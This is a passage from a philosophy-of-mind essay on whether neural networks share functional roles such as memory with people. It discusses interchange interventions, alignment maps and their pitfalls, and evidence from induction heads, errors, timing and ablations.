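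2. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, for example by holding the variable at 1, and lets everything that depends on it change as usual.
3. A map translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.
4. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

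If L is the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network, the last condition is

**τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(Hⱼ), where j = ω(i).**

Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. Run(Lᵢ) is the set of values that all the network's variables take after the intervention.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within each pair, "same" or "different", is the same for both pairs. Two circles match two squares, and a circle with a square matches a star with a triangle. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, though chimpanzees and very young children need some training with symbols.

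One algorithm for the task has three steps. B₁ is 1 if the first two objects are the same and 0 if they differ, B₂ does the same for the other two, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The network receives four inputs, X₁ to X₄, each of which is 0 or 1 here. It has two layers of four units and an output Y:

- **First layer:** H₁ = max(0, X₁ − X₂), H₂ = max(0, X₂ − X₁), H₃ = max(0, X₃ − X₄), H₄ = max(0, X₄ − X₃)
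- **Second layer:** K₁ = max(0, H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄), K₂ = max(0, H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂), K₃ = H₁ + H₂, K₄ = H₃ + H₄
- **Output:** Y = max(0, K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄)

The map sets B₁ to 1 when H₁ and H₂ are equal, B₂ to 1 when H₃ and H₄ are equal, and C to 1 when Y is zero. The second layer doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

In an interchange intervention, we run the network on one input, the base, but replace some of its internal values with those from a run on another input, the source. The table shows what happens when we replace H₃ and H₄, which together correspond to B₂.

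| | Base | Source | Base with the source's H₃ and H₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| First layer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output Y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Translation of Y | C = 0 | C = 0 | C = 1 |

We can check the last column by translating first. In the algorithm, the base gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, and the source gives B₂ = 0. Putting the source's B₂ into the base makes both variables 0, so C becomes 1 and the two routes agree. This result is informative because the base and the source both had the answer 0, so the network could not have produced a 1 by repeating either answer.

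A full test repeats this for every pair of base and source, which makes 256 pairs for B₂ alone. It also does the same for B₁ and for both together. The proportion of correct results is the interchange-intervention accuracy. In larger networks, researchers estimate it from a sample.

### The choice of model sets the grain

The same network also matches other models. A coarser model might have only the four inputs and the answer. The network matches it, but so does a table listing the answer for each of the sixteen possible input combinations. A finer model might replace B₁ with two variables, one for "X₁ is greater" and another for "X₂ is greater". The network matches this model too, because H₁ and H₂ record the two cases separately. Another network might record only the size of the difference between X₁ and X₂. It would match the original algorithm but not the finer model.

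The test can't determine which grain to use, because the researcher supplies the model. If the model for memory contains only "store" and "retrieve", even a perfect score is evidence only for a match at that grain. The search for a closed description starts instead from what a system's own variables predict.

### Alignment maps

In the small network, each variable has its own units, but this is rarely true of networks that learn from examples. When Geiger and several colleagues trained a network on the comparison task in 2024, they could not find separate groups of units for B₁ and B₂, but they did find the variables after rotating the space of activations.

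Suppose a variable depends on the sum of two units' activations. The base activations are 3 and 1, with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The source activations are 0 and 2, with a sum of 2. To give the base the source's sum while keeping its own difference, we have to change both activations, to 2 and 0. Apart from scale and sign, taking sums and differences is a rotation by 45 degrees.

This kind of translation is called an alignment map. Researchers usually find one by distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map until interchange interventions on the network give the results the algorithm predicts. They then measure the map's accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

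Spreading variables over many units relaxes Chalmers's requirement that each part of a state have its own physical region. He had warned that without some such requirement, the extra structure would not constrain the system. Geiger and colleagues give a small example of the problem. A second circuit works out the answer to the comparison task from all four inputs in a single step. It also checks whether the first pair match, but never uses the result. We can still define a variable for "the second pair match" by comparing the unused check with the answer. To "set" the first pair to "different", we then have to rewrite the rule that produces the answer. With enough such rewriting, the second circuit counts as implementing the three-step algorithm, although many people would deny that it does.

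### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. With no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Each layer preserves all the information in the input.
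3. Each layer has some state that would lead to any given output.
4. The network is large enough, and has enough layers in the right order, to fit the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The first four assumptions hold at least approximately for many networks. The proof works because each layer preserves the whole input, so a complicated enough map can calculate any of the algorithm's variables from any layer. After an intervention, the map can assign the network an internal state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The structure that the test seems to find in the network may therefore be in the map instead.

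A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced. The algorithm then outputs the other name. The researchers used four sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Only the two larger sizes learned the task.

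With a complex enough map, randomly initialised models of all four sizes reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy, even though they had learned nothing and could not complete the sentences. These models don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem arises in practice even where the proof does not apply. In the comparison task, however, even complex maps reached no more than about 50 per cent for an algorithm that just copies the first object, probably because the map guaranteed by the theorem was too complicated to learn.

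The theorem is a mathematical version of liberalism. If two mechanisms share a role whenever some map makes them pass the test, then any two networks that satisfy the theorem's assumptions and perform the same task share every role in every algorithm for that task. Matching inputs and outputs would be enough for sharing a role, as Putnam had claimed, and the results for random models suggest that sometimes even that wouldn't be necessary.

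Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. Anyone who has the map can use it to control the network, and it correctly predicts the result of every intervention the algorithm covers. They conclude that implementing an algorithm is easy, and that we should ask which implementations explain something. That is a reasonable position for someone who studies computation, but a functionalist needs to restrict the maps or add a condition of her own. If having memory just means implementing the right algorithm, and implementing it is easy, then having memory is easy too.

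### Limits on the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which form new variables by adding and scaling activations. A unit in the next layer also begins by adding up scaled activations, so the network can easily use any information that a linear map can find. With rotations, a Pythia model with random weights no longer passes the test. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, its score rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

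A test that allows only linear maps risks chauvinism, because it could miss a variable stored in a non-linear way. Small recurrent networks, for example, can learn to store a sequence in onion-like layers, with each symbol's position recorded by the size of a signal rather than its direction. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model in 2025, though Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts have non-linear representations. Allowing only linear maps is a good default for today's language models, but it is a hypothesis about how they store information, not part of what it means to share a role.

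Another option is to allow complex maps but penalise them. The maps needed for the Pythia model became simpler during training. A map with eight layers worked at every stage, including before training, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later. Training may therefore make the variable easier to find, even if a complicated map could already find it in the untrained network.

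Nobody has a principled way to set the penalty for a map's complexity. Suppose a linear map scores 95 per cent and an eight-layer map scores 100. The eight-layer map wins by 96 to 95 if the penalty is half a point per layer, but loses by 92 to 95 if it is a full point. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small networks trained to read information out of a larger one, and never settled it. Reporting accuracy at every level of complexity, with a random network for comparison, avoids the need to choose a single penalty.

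### Spurious matches with linear maps

Even linear maps can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained maps for an absurd rule under which a masculine subject takes a singular verb ("the man is") and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman are"). Language models don't follow this rule. But one direction in their activations separates masculine from feminine subjects, another makes the next verb singular or plural, and a map can join the two.

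In the invented example below, a positive number value makes the verb plural. The network doesn't use gender at all in choosing the verb.

| | Gender | Number | Sum | Gender minus number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Base with the source's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Replacing the base's sum with the source's makes the number value positive, so the verb changes from "is" to "are". The map itself created the connection that makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

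In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, a rotation followed by an adjustable linear step on two dimensions was enough to produce the effect on sentences the map hadn't seen. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, though Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations alone can also produce false matches under stricter conditions.

Their other example is harder to dismiss, because a researcher might well expect to find the proposed variable. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1 per cent of the time, and it might do so by keeping track of whether to carry a one. If so, giving the sum 27 + 64, which needs a carry, the "carry" value from 18 + 11, which doesn't, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't find such a variable, but the slightly richer map could. Yet when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the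 model was still right 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 99.1 per cent when they removed two random dimensions.

The two dimensions were enough to control the answer after an intervention, but the model hardly needed them for ordinary addition. This is strong evidence against the match, though not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Geiger and colleagues say that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state could be wrong. Intervening through a map can create a use that wasn't there before, so researchers should also check what happens when they remove the supposed variable during normal operation.

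### New inputs

Geiger and colleagues' own remedy is to test for generalisation. If a child really compares two relations, she should be able to do it with arrows pointing up and down after learning with shapes and faces. Likewise, an account of a network's algorithm should help us predict what the network will do with inputs that were not used to find the map.

The small network would fail one such test. It works perfectly with zeros and ones, but suppose the inputs are 200, 0, 1 and 0. Both pairs differ, so C should be 1. The differences are 200 and 1, so the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which the map translates as C = 0. The network makes the same error whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other, unless the smaller one is zero. A perfect score on zeros and ones is therefore evidence for the algorithm only within a limited range of inputs.

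Testing generalisation also exposed the false match in the random Pythia model. The original experiment tested the map on new sentences, but with names it had been trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names, even a complex map failed on the random model. On the trained model, the complex map still worked perfectly and a linear one worked reasonably well. Testing generalisation is the most convincing of the three remedies because it distinguished the network that had learned the task from the one that hadn't, without assuming in advance how the network stored information.

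There is also evidence that linear maps are useful in practice. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which variables found with such maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers should be able to do so in Turkish lira as well as Canadian dollars.

The scope of the claim should determine how different the new inputs are. The map from gender to verb number passed a test on new sentences of the same kind. A test with new names would probably be too easy for a claim about language in general, and a test in a language the model had never seen would be unfair for a claim about English. Someone who claims that a network remembers lists of words should test it on lists of other words, but the broader claim that it has memory requires tests that go well beyond lists.

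### Several algorithms in one network

More than one algorithm can also fit a network that is small enough for researchers to check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of interpretability research guarantee a unique explanation of a network's behaviour. They studied small networks that compute simple logical functions, such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms fitted one such network perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several different parts of the network. More than one explanation remained even when simpler ones were preferred.

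XOR has more than one natural algorithm. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then answers yes if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then answers yes if either check succeeds. Both algorithms produce the same outputs using different inner variables, so someone who asks which variables the network uses may get two answers.

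Several descriptions of one system can be compatible. The comparison network fits both the three-step algorithm and the finer model with two variables for each pair, and both describe the same process. Chalmers also allows that a system can objectively implement many automata, much as one computer can run several programs. The results become troubling when the descriptions compete. According to Shagrir, cases in which one system simultaneously implements the automata for different minds undermine the idea that the right computation is enough for a mind. Chalmers would say that such a system has two minds. That answer is possible for a computer running two large programs, but much less attractive if the two "programs" are rival readings of the same few units.

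Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict and control a network. That standard suits an engineer who wants to correct an error. Someone comparing faculties has more reason to want a unique explanation, because two systems could share one explanatory algorithm and differ on another.

Two papers from 2026 clarify the problem but don't solve it. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines when several circuits in a network can produce the same behaviour. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables also requires dividing the network into blocks and assigning each block to one variable.

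In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an interpretation without first stating what it is. This could be valuable when nobody has a good model of a faculty, because researchers don't have to guess the algorithm. But they still have to choose a map, since Sun and Toneva note that more than one alignment can exist between the same two models.

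### Passing the test for memory

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the clause "a suitable cue retrieves what the trace stores" applies to a network. She gives the network one list that pairs "rapid" with "fast" and another that pairs "rapid" with "quick". She then copies the activations that her map identifies as the trace of the second list into a run on the first. If the clause applies, the cue "rapid" should now produce "quick". If this also works for new words, with a simple map, and removing the trace prevents recall in normal operation, she has good evidence that the network contains a state with that part of memory's role. This is much better evidence than correct answers alone, because a table of answers could also give those but has no separate trace to exchange.

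She has not yet tested the other clauses about memory, such as those on forgetting and guiding action. Restricting the map doesn't help, because the model leaves these clauses out. She could add them and test again, but she would still have to decide which ones belong to memory.

A failure is also hard to interpret. The researcher may have looked in the wrong layer, used too simple a map or proposed the wrong algorithm. Researchers using rotations couldn't find a variable for carrying the one in Llama 3.1, yet the model adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Similarly, a network without the trace that one theory of memory describes might retrieve information in some other way, and whether that counts as memory depends on how much detail must match.

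Comparing networks with people is also difficult because researchers can't intervene on human brains as freely. Geiger and colleagues begin by imagining scientists who could record and alter any activity in a brain as precisely as they liked, which is nearly possible with neural networks. Researchers can swap the traces of two word lists inside a network, for example, but not in a student who has just learned the lists. So even when the network passes every test, the claim that human memory fits the same model has to rest on other evidence, such as the mistakes people make, how long they take and what they lose after brain damage.

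## Testing for a shared role by errors, timing and damage

Mistakes, timing and the effects of damage can help show whether two systems that give the same answers reach them in the same way. Researchers can collect this evidence from networks as well as people.

### The same answers by the same process

Zenon Pylyshyn called a program and a person weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. In *Computation and cognition* (Pylyshyn, 2010; first printed in 1980), he took literally the idea that people and computers both follow rules for handling symbols. On that view, a theory of thinking has to describe the procedure people use.

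A signature is a characteristic pattern of errors, timing or breakdown that indicates how a system does a task. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, discusses four kinds of evidence for strong equivalence: the relative difficulty of different problems, the errors, the intermediate states, and whether a change in beliefs affects performance. Difficulty, errors and intermediate states would all help to tell bubble sort from merge sort, which produce the same alphabetical list. The number of comparisons grows at a different rate in each:

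| Names in the list | Bubble sort, full run | Merge sort, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 17 |
| 16 | 120 | 49 |
| 32 | 496 | 129 |

A laptop is much faster than a clerk with index cards, so we can't infer anything about their methods from their absolute speeds. But if the clerk takes about four times as long whenever the pile doubles, she probably isn't using merge sort. We could also interrupt her and check the order of the cards. With eight names, two passes of bubble sort put the last two in place at the end of the list, whereas two rounds of merging produce two sorted halves.

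Timing is harder to use with language models. A standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard, and its speed in seconds depends on the hardware. A better test might be whether the number of tokens a model writes before it answers grows with difficulty, as human response times do.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* makes the more general objection that timing and similar evidence can't favour one computational model over another unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. If a comparison could be any sort of brain event, we would have no reason to expect more comparisons to take more time. This is a good reason for psychologists to work with neuroscientists, but it doesn't rule out multiple realizability. The links between computational and physical states could be regular within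 people and within a machine without being the same in both.

### Shared successes and shared mistakes

Suppose a child and a program both answer 35 when asked for 52 − 17. Any correct method gives 35, so we learn almost nothing about their methods from this agreement. If both answer 45, and then both give 55 for 84 − 39, they are probably both taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If programs with this fault answer 45 half the time, and programs with other faults do so one time in a hundred, a single answer of 45 multiplies the odds in favour of this fault by fifty.

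The absence of a human mistake is also informative. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. The people could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of up to twenty without error. The models were close to perfect on the other tasks as well. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models make some human-like errors when they have to recognise items. They tend to "recognise" a word that wasn't on the list but is closely related to the words that were. Their recall is still nearly perfect.

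Shared mistakes are much weaker evidence if someone trained the machine to make them. Centaur is a language model that researchers trained further on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments, and it predicts people's choices well. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that its training rewarded agreement with people, so we can't infer a human-like process from that agreement, an inference they call the ascription fallacy. They also found that other language models, given only information about one of the tasks, sometimes predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Their objection about training holds without this experiment, which used only 300 decisions and estimated probabilities by repeating each question at a setting that makes a model's answers vary very little.

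Different mechanisms can also share a weakness. People remember the beginning and end of a list best, and *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a similar bias in transformers and in state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention. If both designs show this pattern, we can't use it to infer which design a third system has.

### Patterns that change with beliefs

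Some patterns come from what people believe about a task. In experiments in the 1970s, people memorised a map of an island and then imagined moving from one place to another. They took longer when the places were further apart, as if scanning a picture at a steady speed. Pylyshyn suspected that they were acting out their knowledge that longer journeys take longer. When people only had to give the direction from the first place to the second, distance made no difference. His rule is that a pattern doesn't come from the mind's basic operations if a change in someone's beliefs or goals changes it.

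By contrast, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing inwards on one and outwards on the other still look unequal after you have measured them and know they match. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, argues that beliefs cannot affect an early part of vision.

Prompts allow a similar test of language models. Wang and colleagues told their models to behave like people with limited memories. In most tasks this had little effect or made the match with people worse, but when the models retold a story, many of their scores moved much closer to people's. By Pylyshyn's rule, the poorer retelling reflects what the models had learned about people, not how they store text. Making a model summarise its material in four notes and answer from the notes alone worked better. Its scores became more like people's, though it didn't always forget the same things.

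### How people recall lists

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words one at a time and then say as many as they can, in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list (temporal contiguity), and more often a later word than an earlier one (forward asymmetry). Lag is a word's position in the list relative to the word just recalled, so the next word is at lag +1 and the previous one at lag −1. From most to least common, the lags people choose are usually +1, −1, +2, −2, +3.

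The context maintenance and retrieval model explains this with a mental context that drifts as the list goes on. In its simplest form, each new word changes the context as follows:

**tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βfᵢ**

Here tᵢ is the context after word i, fᵢ is the word itself, β sets how much a new word changes the context, and ρ shrinks the old context so that the total stays the same size. If β is 0.7, then ρ is about 0.71. After three words, the third word has a weight of 0.70 in the context, the second 0.50 and the first 0.36.

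The model links each word to the context just before it. Recalling a word brings back the word and its linked context, and both make the model more likely to recall words with similar contexts. The word was part of the context only for later words, so it makes only those more likely. The old context resembles the contexts of neighbours on both sides, so it does this for earlier and later words. The table shows the strength of each effect and a mixture that gives the old context four times as much weight as the word.

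| Lag | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the word itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| From its old context | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Mixture | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The mixture produces the human order of preference. With β = 1 and no contribution from the old context, the same model would always go to the next word, so a system can fit this model without recalling lists the way people do.

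### Induction heads

An attention head is one of the attention operations that run in parallel in a transformer's layer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "light cat table water" and later "cat", the head gives a high weight to "table" and makes it a more likely next word.

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, argued that these heads resemble the context maintenance and retrieval model of human memory. In one circuit, a head finds the earlier "cat" and passes its position to a second head, which looks one place later and finds "table". Similarly, in the human model, a word brings back its context, which brings back another word. The match isn't exact, because the human context builds up word by word while a transformer can process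 all the positions at once. In another circuit, one head labels each token with the token before it, so a second head only has to find the token with the label "cat". Both circuits predict "table", but only the first closely resembles the human model.

To compare the heads with human recall, the researchers gave twelve language models 100 common tokens in random order, then repeated the sequence. For each token in the second copy, they measured how strongly a head favoured tokens up to five places before or after that token's first occurrence. Many induction heads favoured nearby tokens, especially later ones. The researchers then fitted the human model to each head. For the 20 heads with the strongest induction pattern, the average distance from the best fit was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable values. For the top 200, the figures were 0.12 and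 0.97. The fitted values of β were roughly in the human range.

The comparison with the bell curve may be less impressive than it looks. The distance is the squared error divided by the variance of the scores. If this is the variance across lags, a flat line would have a distance of 1, and the bell curve did hardly any better. This is odd, because a narrow bell curve can produce a peak at any single lag. The comparison also used the heads' raw scores, before the network turns them into weights, rather than the words the model predicted.

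Ji-An and colleagues also removed the 10% of each model's heads that best fitted the human model, then tested the models on 2,000 ordinary texts. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token than the 50th, which shows how much it learns from earlier text. In most models, removing these heads reduced this advantage more than removing random heads did. The heads therefore contribute to this learning, but the researchers acknowledge that the reason may be something other than their resemblance to human memory. Other heads can also compensate for the removed ones, which can hide part of the damage.

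### Later experiments

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained their own versions of GPT-2 and found a narrower effect. The heads' preference for nearby tokens usually faded over two to four places, whereas contiguity in people extends over much longer spans. The gradual fading appeared only in the forward direction. The models' predictions strongly favoured only the next token, and removing about 5 per cent of the heads eliminated this preference.

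In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested larger models from four families. Each model saw 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one from the middle. Most versions favoured the word that had originally come next (lag +1), but did not also favour words at lags −1 and +2 as people do. One version of Mistral gave the next word a probability of 4.3 per cent with one induction head removed, 1.4 per cent with 100 removed, and 6.9 per cent with 100 random heads removed instead. In another task, Llama had to repeat lists of 14 letters, and its probability of going from one letter to the next correctly was 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90.

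These results show clearly that induction heads help to repeat sequences. They are weaker evidence that the models can't recall more freely. Mistry and colleagues point out that people receive instructions in memory experiments, but their models did not. A person who recited the list would also go from each word to the next. A fairer comparison would instruct the model to recall the words in any order.

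Two other papers narrow the claims about what induction heads do. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes learning from examples in the prompt mainly to function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". These heads often have fairly high induction scores, so removing induction-like heads may also remove some function vector heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) distinguishes whether a head shows the induction pattern from whether the model relies on it, and tests for reliance by comparing the effects of removing induction heads with those of removing random heads.

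A different head may help models remember when something happened. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, asked 97 people who had recently read *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* which of two passages came first. Like the people, two Llama models were more accurate when the passages were further apart. Shuffling the book in blocks of four sentences made little difference to the models, so they weren't relying mainly on the plot. In each model, a single head retrieved a signal of each passage's position. Removing the signal reduced accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent, to near chance, and strengthening it in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9 per cent.

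This is strong evidence about the models but weaker evidence about people, who might have used the plot. It would be unreasonable to ask them to read a whole shuffled novel to rule that out. Almost any imprecise record of position would make distant passages easier to put in order, so the shared pattern doesn't identify a particular mechanism.

### Damage

Damage is most informative when each of two injuries impairs a task that the other spares. If removing one part of a system harms translation but not copying, the reason may be that copying is easier. But if removing another part harms copying but not translation, difficulty alone can't explain both results, and the two tasks probably depend on partly separate processes.

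Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found this pattern in Llama 2. Some induction heads copy single tokens, while others copy the meanings of whole words. Removing the meaning heads made the model worse at translating and finding synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing the token heads had the opposite effect, and without 32 of them the model paraphrased sentences it should have copied exactly. The researchers compare the damaged model to a patient who, after a brain injury, read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school". Both seem to have a route through meaning that survives damage to a more literal one. But reading aloud is a different task from copying text, and the results were less clear in a Pythia model.

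Removing either kind of head alone did not impair the copying of English words, because the other kind could do it. So a part can contribute to a task even if removing it has no visible effect.

Bajaj and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, makes it harder for people to recall the context in which they learned something. Losing induction heads also weakens a network's recall of neighbouring items. But people with amnesia can usually still repeat a short list immediately, whereas Llama lost the ability to repeat a list when it lost its induction heads. Llama's list had fourteen letters, more than most healthy people can repeat, so the tasks aren't quite equivalent. Still, the effects of the damage suggest that these heads may have as much in common with short-term memory for order as with episodic memory.

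### Checking the clauses

We can now compare the results with the six clauses about memory, which range from storage to recalling items that occurred close together in time. The evidence on forgetting comes from whole models because nobody can give an induction head a memory test on its own.

| Clause | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An experience leaves a stored trace | The network keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens | Met, within one text |
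| A cue retrieves what the trace stores | A repeated word makes the word that followed it more likely | Met |
| What the system retrieves joins with its desires to guide action | These experiments measured only recall and prediction | Untested |
| Traces fade on a typical curve | Models repeat twenty digits perfectly | Failed |
| The system remembers items it generated better | These experiments didn't compare the two kinds of item | Untested |
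| Recalling one item favours its neighbours in time | Heads favour several neighbours, but predictions favour mainly the next word | Partly met |

There is some reason to expect a standard transformer to fail the test of generated items. The same tokens in the same positions produce the same activations, whether the model or someone else wrote them. An experiment that used different prompts for the two conditions might find an advantage for generated items, but that advantage would come from the different text, not from producing the words.

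If the role of memory is only to store information and retrieve it with a cue, induction heads share it. If the role also includes guiding action together with desires, we don't yet know whether they do. If it includes human forgetting or the full pattern of free recall, current evidence is against a match. A clause between these last two grains might require only that recalling an item makes recalling the next one more likely. Induction heads would satisfy that clause, but so would a tape recorder wound to the right place.

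The heads might still qualify under a rule that requires most of the clauses. If each clause is worth one point and the pass mark is four, the heads clearly earn two points and need two more from action, generated items and neighbours. If storage, retrieval and action are worth four points each and the pass mark is twelve, the heads have eight points and pass only if they also meet the clause on action, which is one of the two that nobody has tested here.

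### Scores instead of a yes or no

Da Pelo and colleagues quote Pylyshyn's 1979 remark that a model with no restrictions could be any Turing machine, while one with every possible restriction would be a whole human being. They conclude that resemblance is a matter of degree. They measure it with the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which Antonio Lieto, one of the researchers, introduced in 2021. Their framework, LAPITHS, combines the grid with tests of whether other systems can produce the same behaviour.

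The grid has three parts. The structural score is the share of the mechanisms in a theory of human cognition that the system also has, with more weight for the more important ones. (The published formula turns this share into a ratio and back again, which hardly changes it.) Generality measures how many kinds of task the system covers, with half the score for sensing and movement. Performance is the average of three comparisons with people, on accuracy, errors and response times. The usual total is:

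**0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × performance**

An invented language model might score as follows:

| Measure | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Has two of four equally important mechanisms | About 0.5 |
| Generality | Covers three of four kinds of thinking, but no sensing or movement | 0.38 |
| Accuracy | 100% correct, compared with 70% for people | 1/(1 + 0.3) = 0.77 |
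| Errors | Don't follow the human pattern | 0 |
| Response time | 1 second, compared with 5 for people | 1/(1 + 0.8) = 0.56 |

The model's performance score is 0.44 and its total is about 0.46. It loses points for being faster and more accurate than people, which makes sense because the scoring measures resemblance to them.

Some details are less sensible. A faster chip would change the response time score without changing the process, so it would be better to compare how response times grow with difficulty. The accuracy formula averages the gaps between model and human across tests before taking the absolute value, so a model that was 20 points better than people on one test and 20 points worse on another would get a perfect score. Generality is also irrelevant to someone comparing only memory.

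Da Pelo and colleagues warn that good performance shouldn't make up for missing mechanisms, but adding the scores together means that a system with none of the mechanisms could still score about 0.5. They check how much the results change with different weights, but the list of mechanisms still has to come from a theory, and someone has to decide how much detail each entry includes. For a single faculty, the separate scores are more useful than the total because they show where the resemblance is.

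### Competence without a human process

A model that scores low on resemblance may still be able to do the task. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's ability merely because its process differs from ours. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A network with a general method for addition is competent even if no human adds that way, whereas a huge table of memorised sums is not, because it can't handle new ones. Competence therefore requires only that the process be general and flexible.

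They also warn against treating every failure as a lack of competence. In one comparison, people seemed to understand complicated nested sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received training and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model may give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one even when it can't answer in the required format. Researchers should check for such obstacles before they use a failure as a signature.

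This is good advice about competence, but competence is different from sharing a functional role. Someone can argue that a language model forgets too little to share the role of human memory without claiming that it remembers badly. A model that repeats twenty digits does better than almost anyone could, and also departs from the human pattern. The charge of chauvinism would be fair if forgetting were not part of what memory is, but that needs a separate argument.

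Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities. They treat these abilities as a template that researchers can revise as they learn how models work, and they expect that this may eventually lead to new categories designed for machines. Such categories could explain a model's strengths and weaknesses better than human categories do. But if "memory" came to mean whatever best explained language models, finding memory in a model would no longer show that the model shared a faculty with people.

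## Deciding when the right grain is unknown

A researcher can know exactly how a network stores and retrieves words and still not know how much of human memory it has to match to count as having memory. The problem is most acute for theories of consciousness, because scientists develop them by studying people and then want to apply them to bees and computers.

Global workspace theory is one leading example. According to the theory, the brain combines information from perception, emotion and memory in a shared workspace and broadcasts the result to many other systems, including those for speech, planning and decisions. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, while more local processing remains unconscious.

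### The specificity problem

Many systems broadcast information, and the theory leaves open how closely they have to resemble the human brain.

| System | What receives the broadcast |
|---|---|
| A tiny artificial network | Two neurons |
| Computers that keep their clocks in step | The other computers |
| An animal without language | Systems for perception, memory and decisions |
| A healthy adult human | All of these, plus systems for speech and for understanding other minds |

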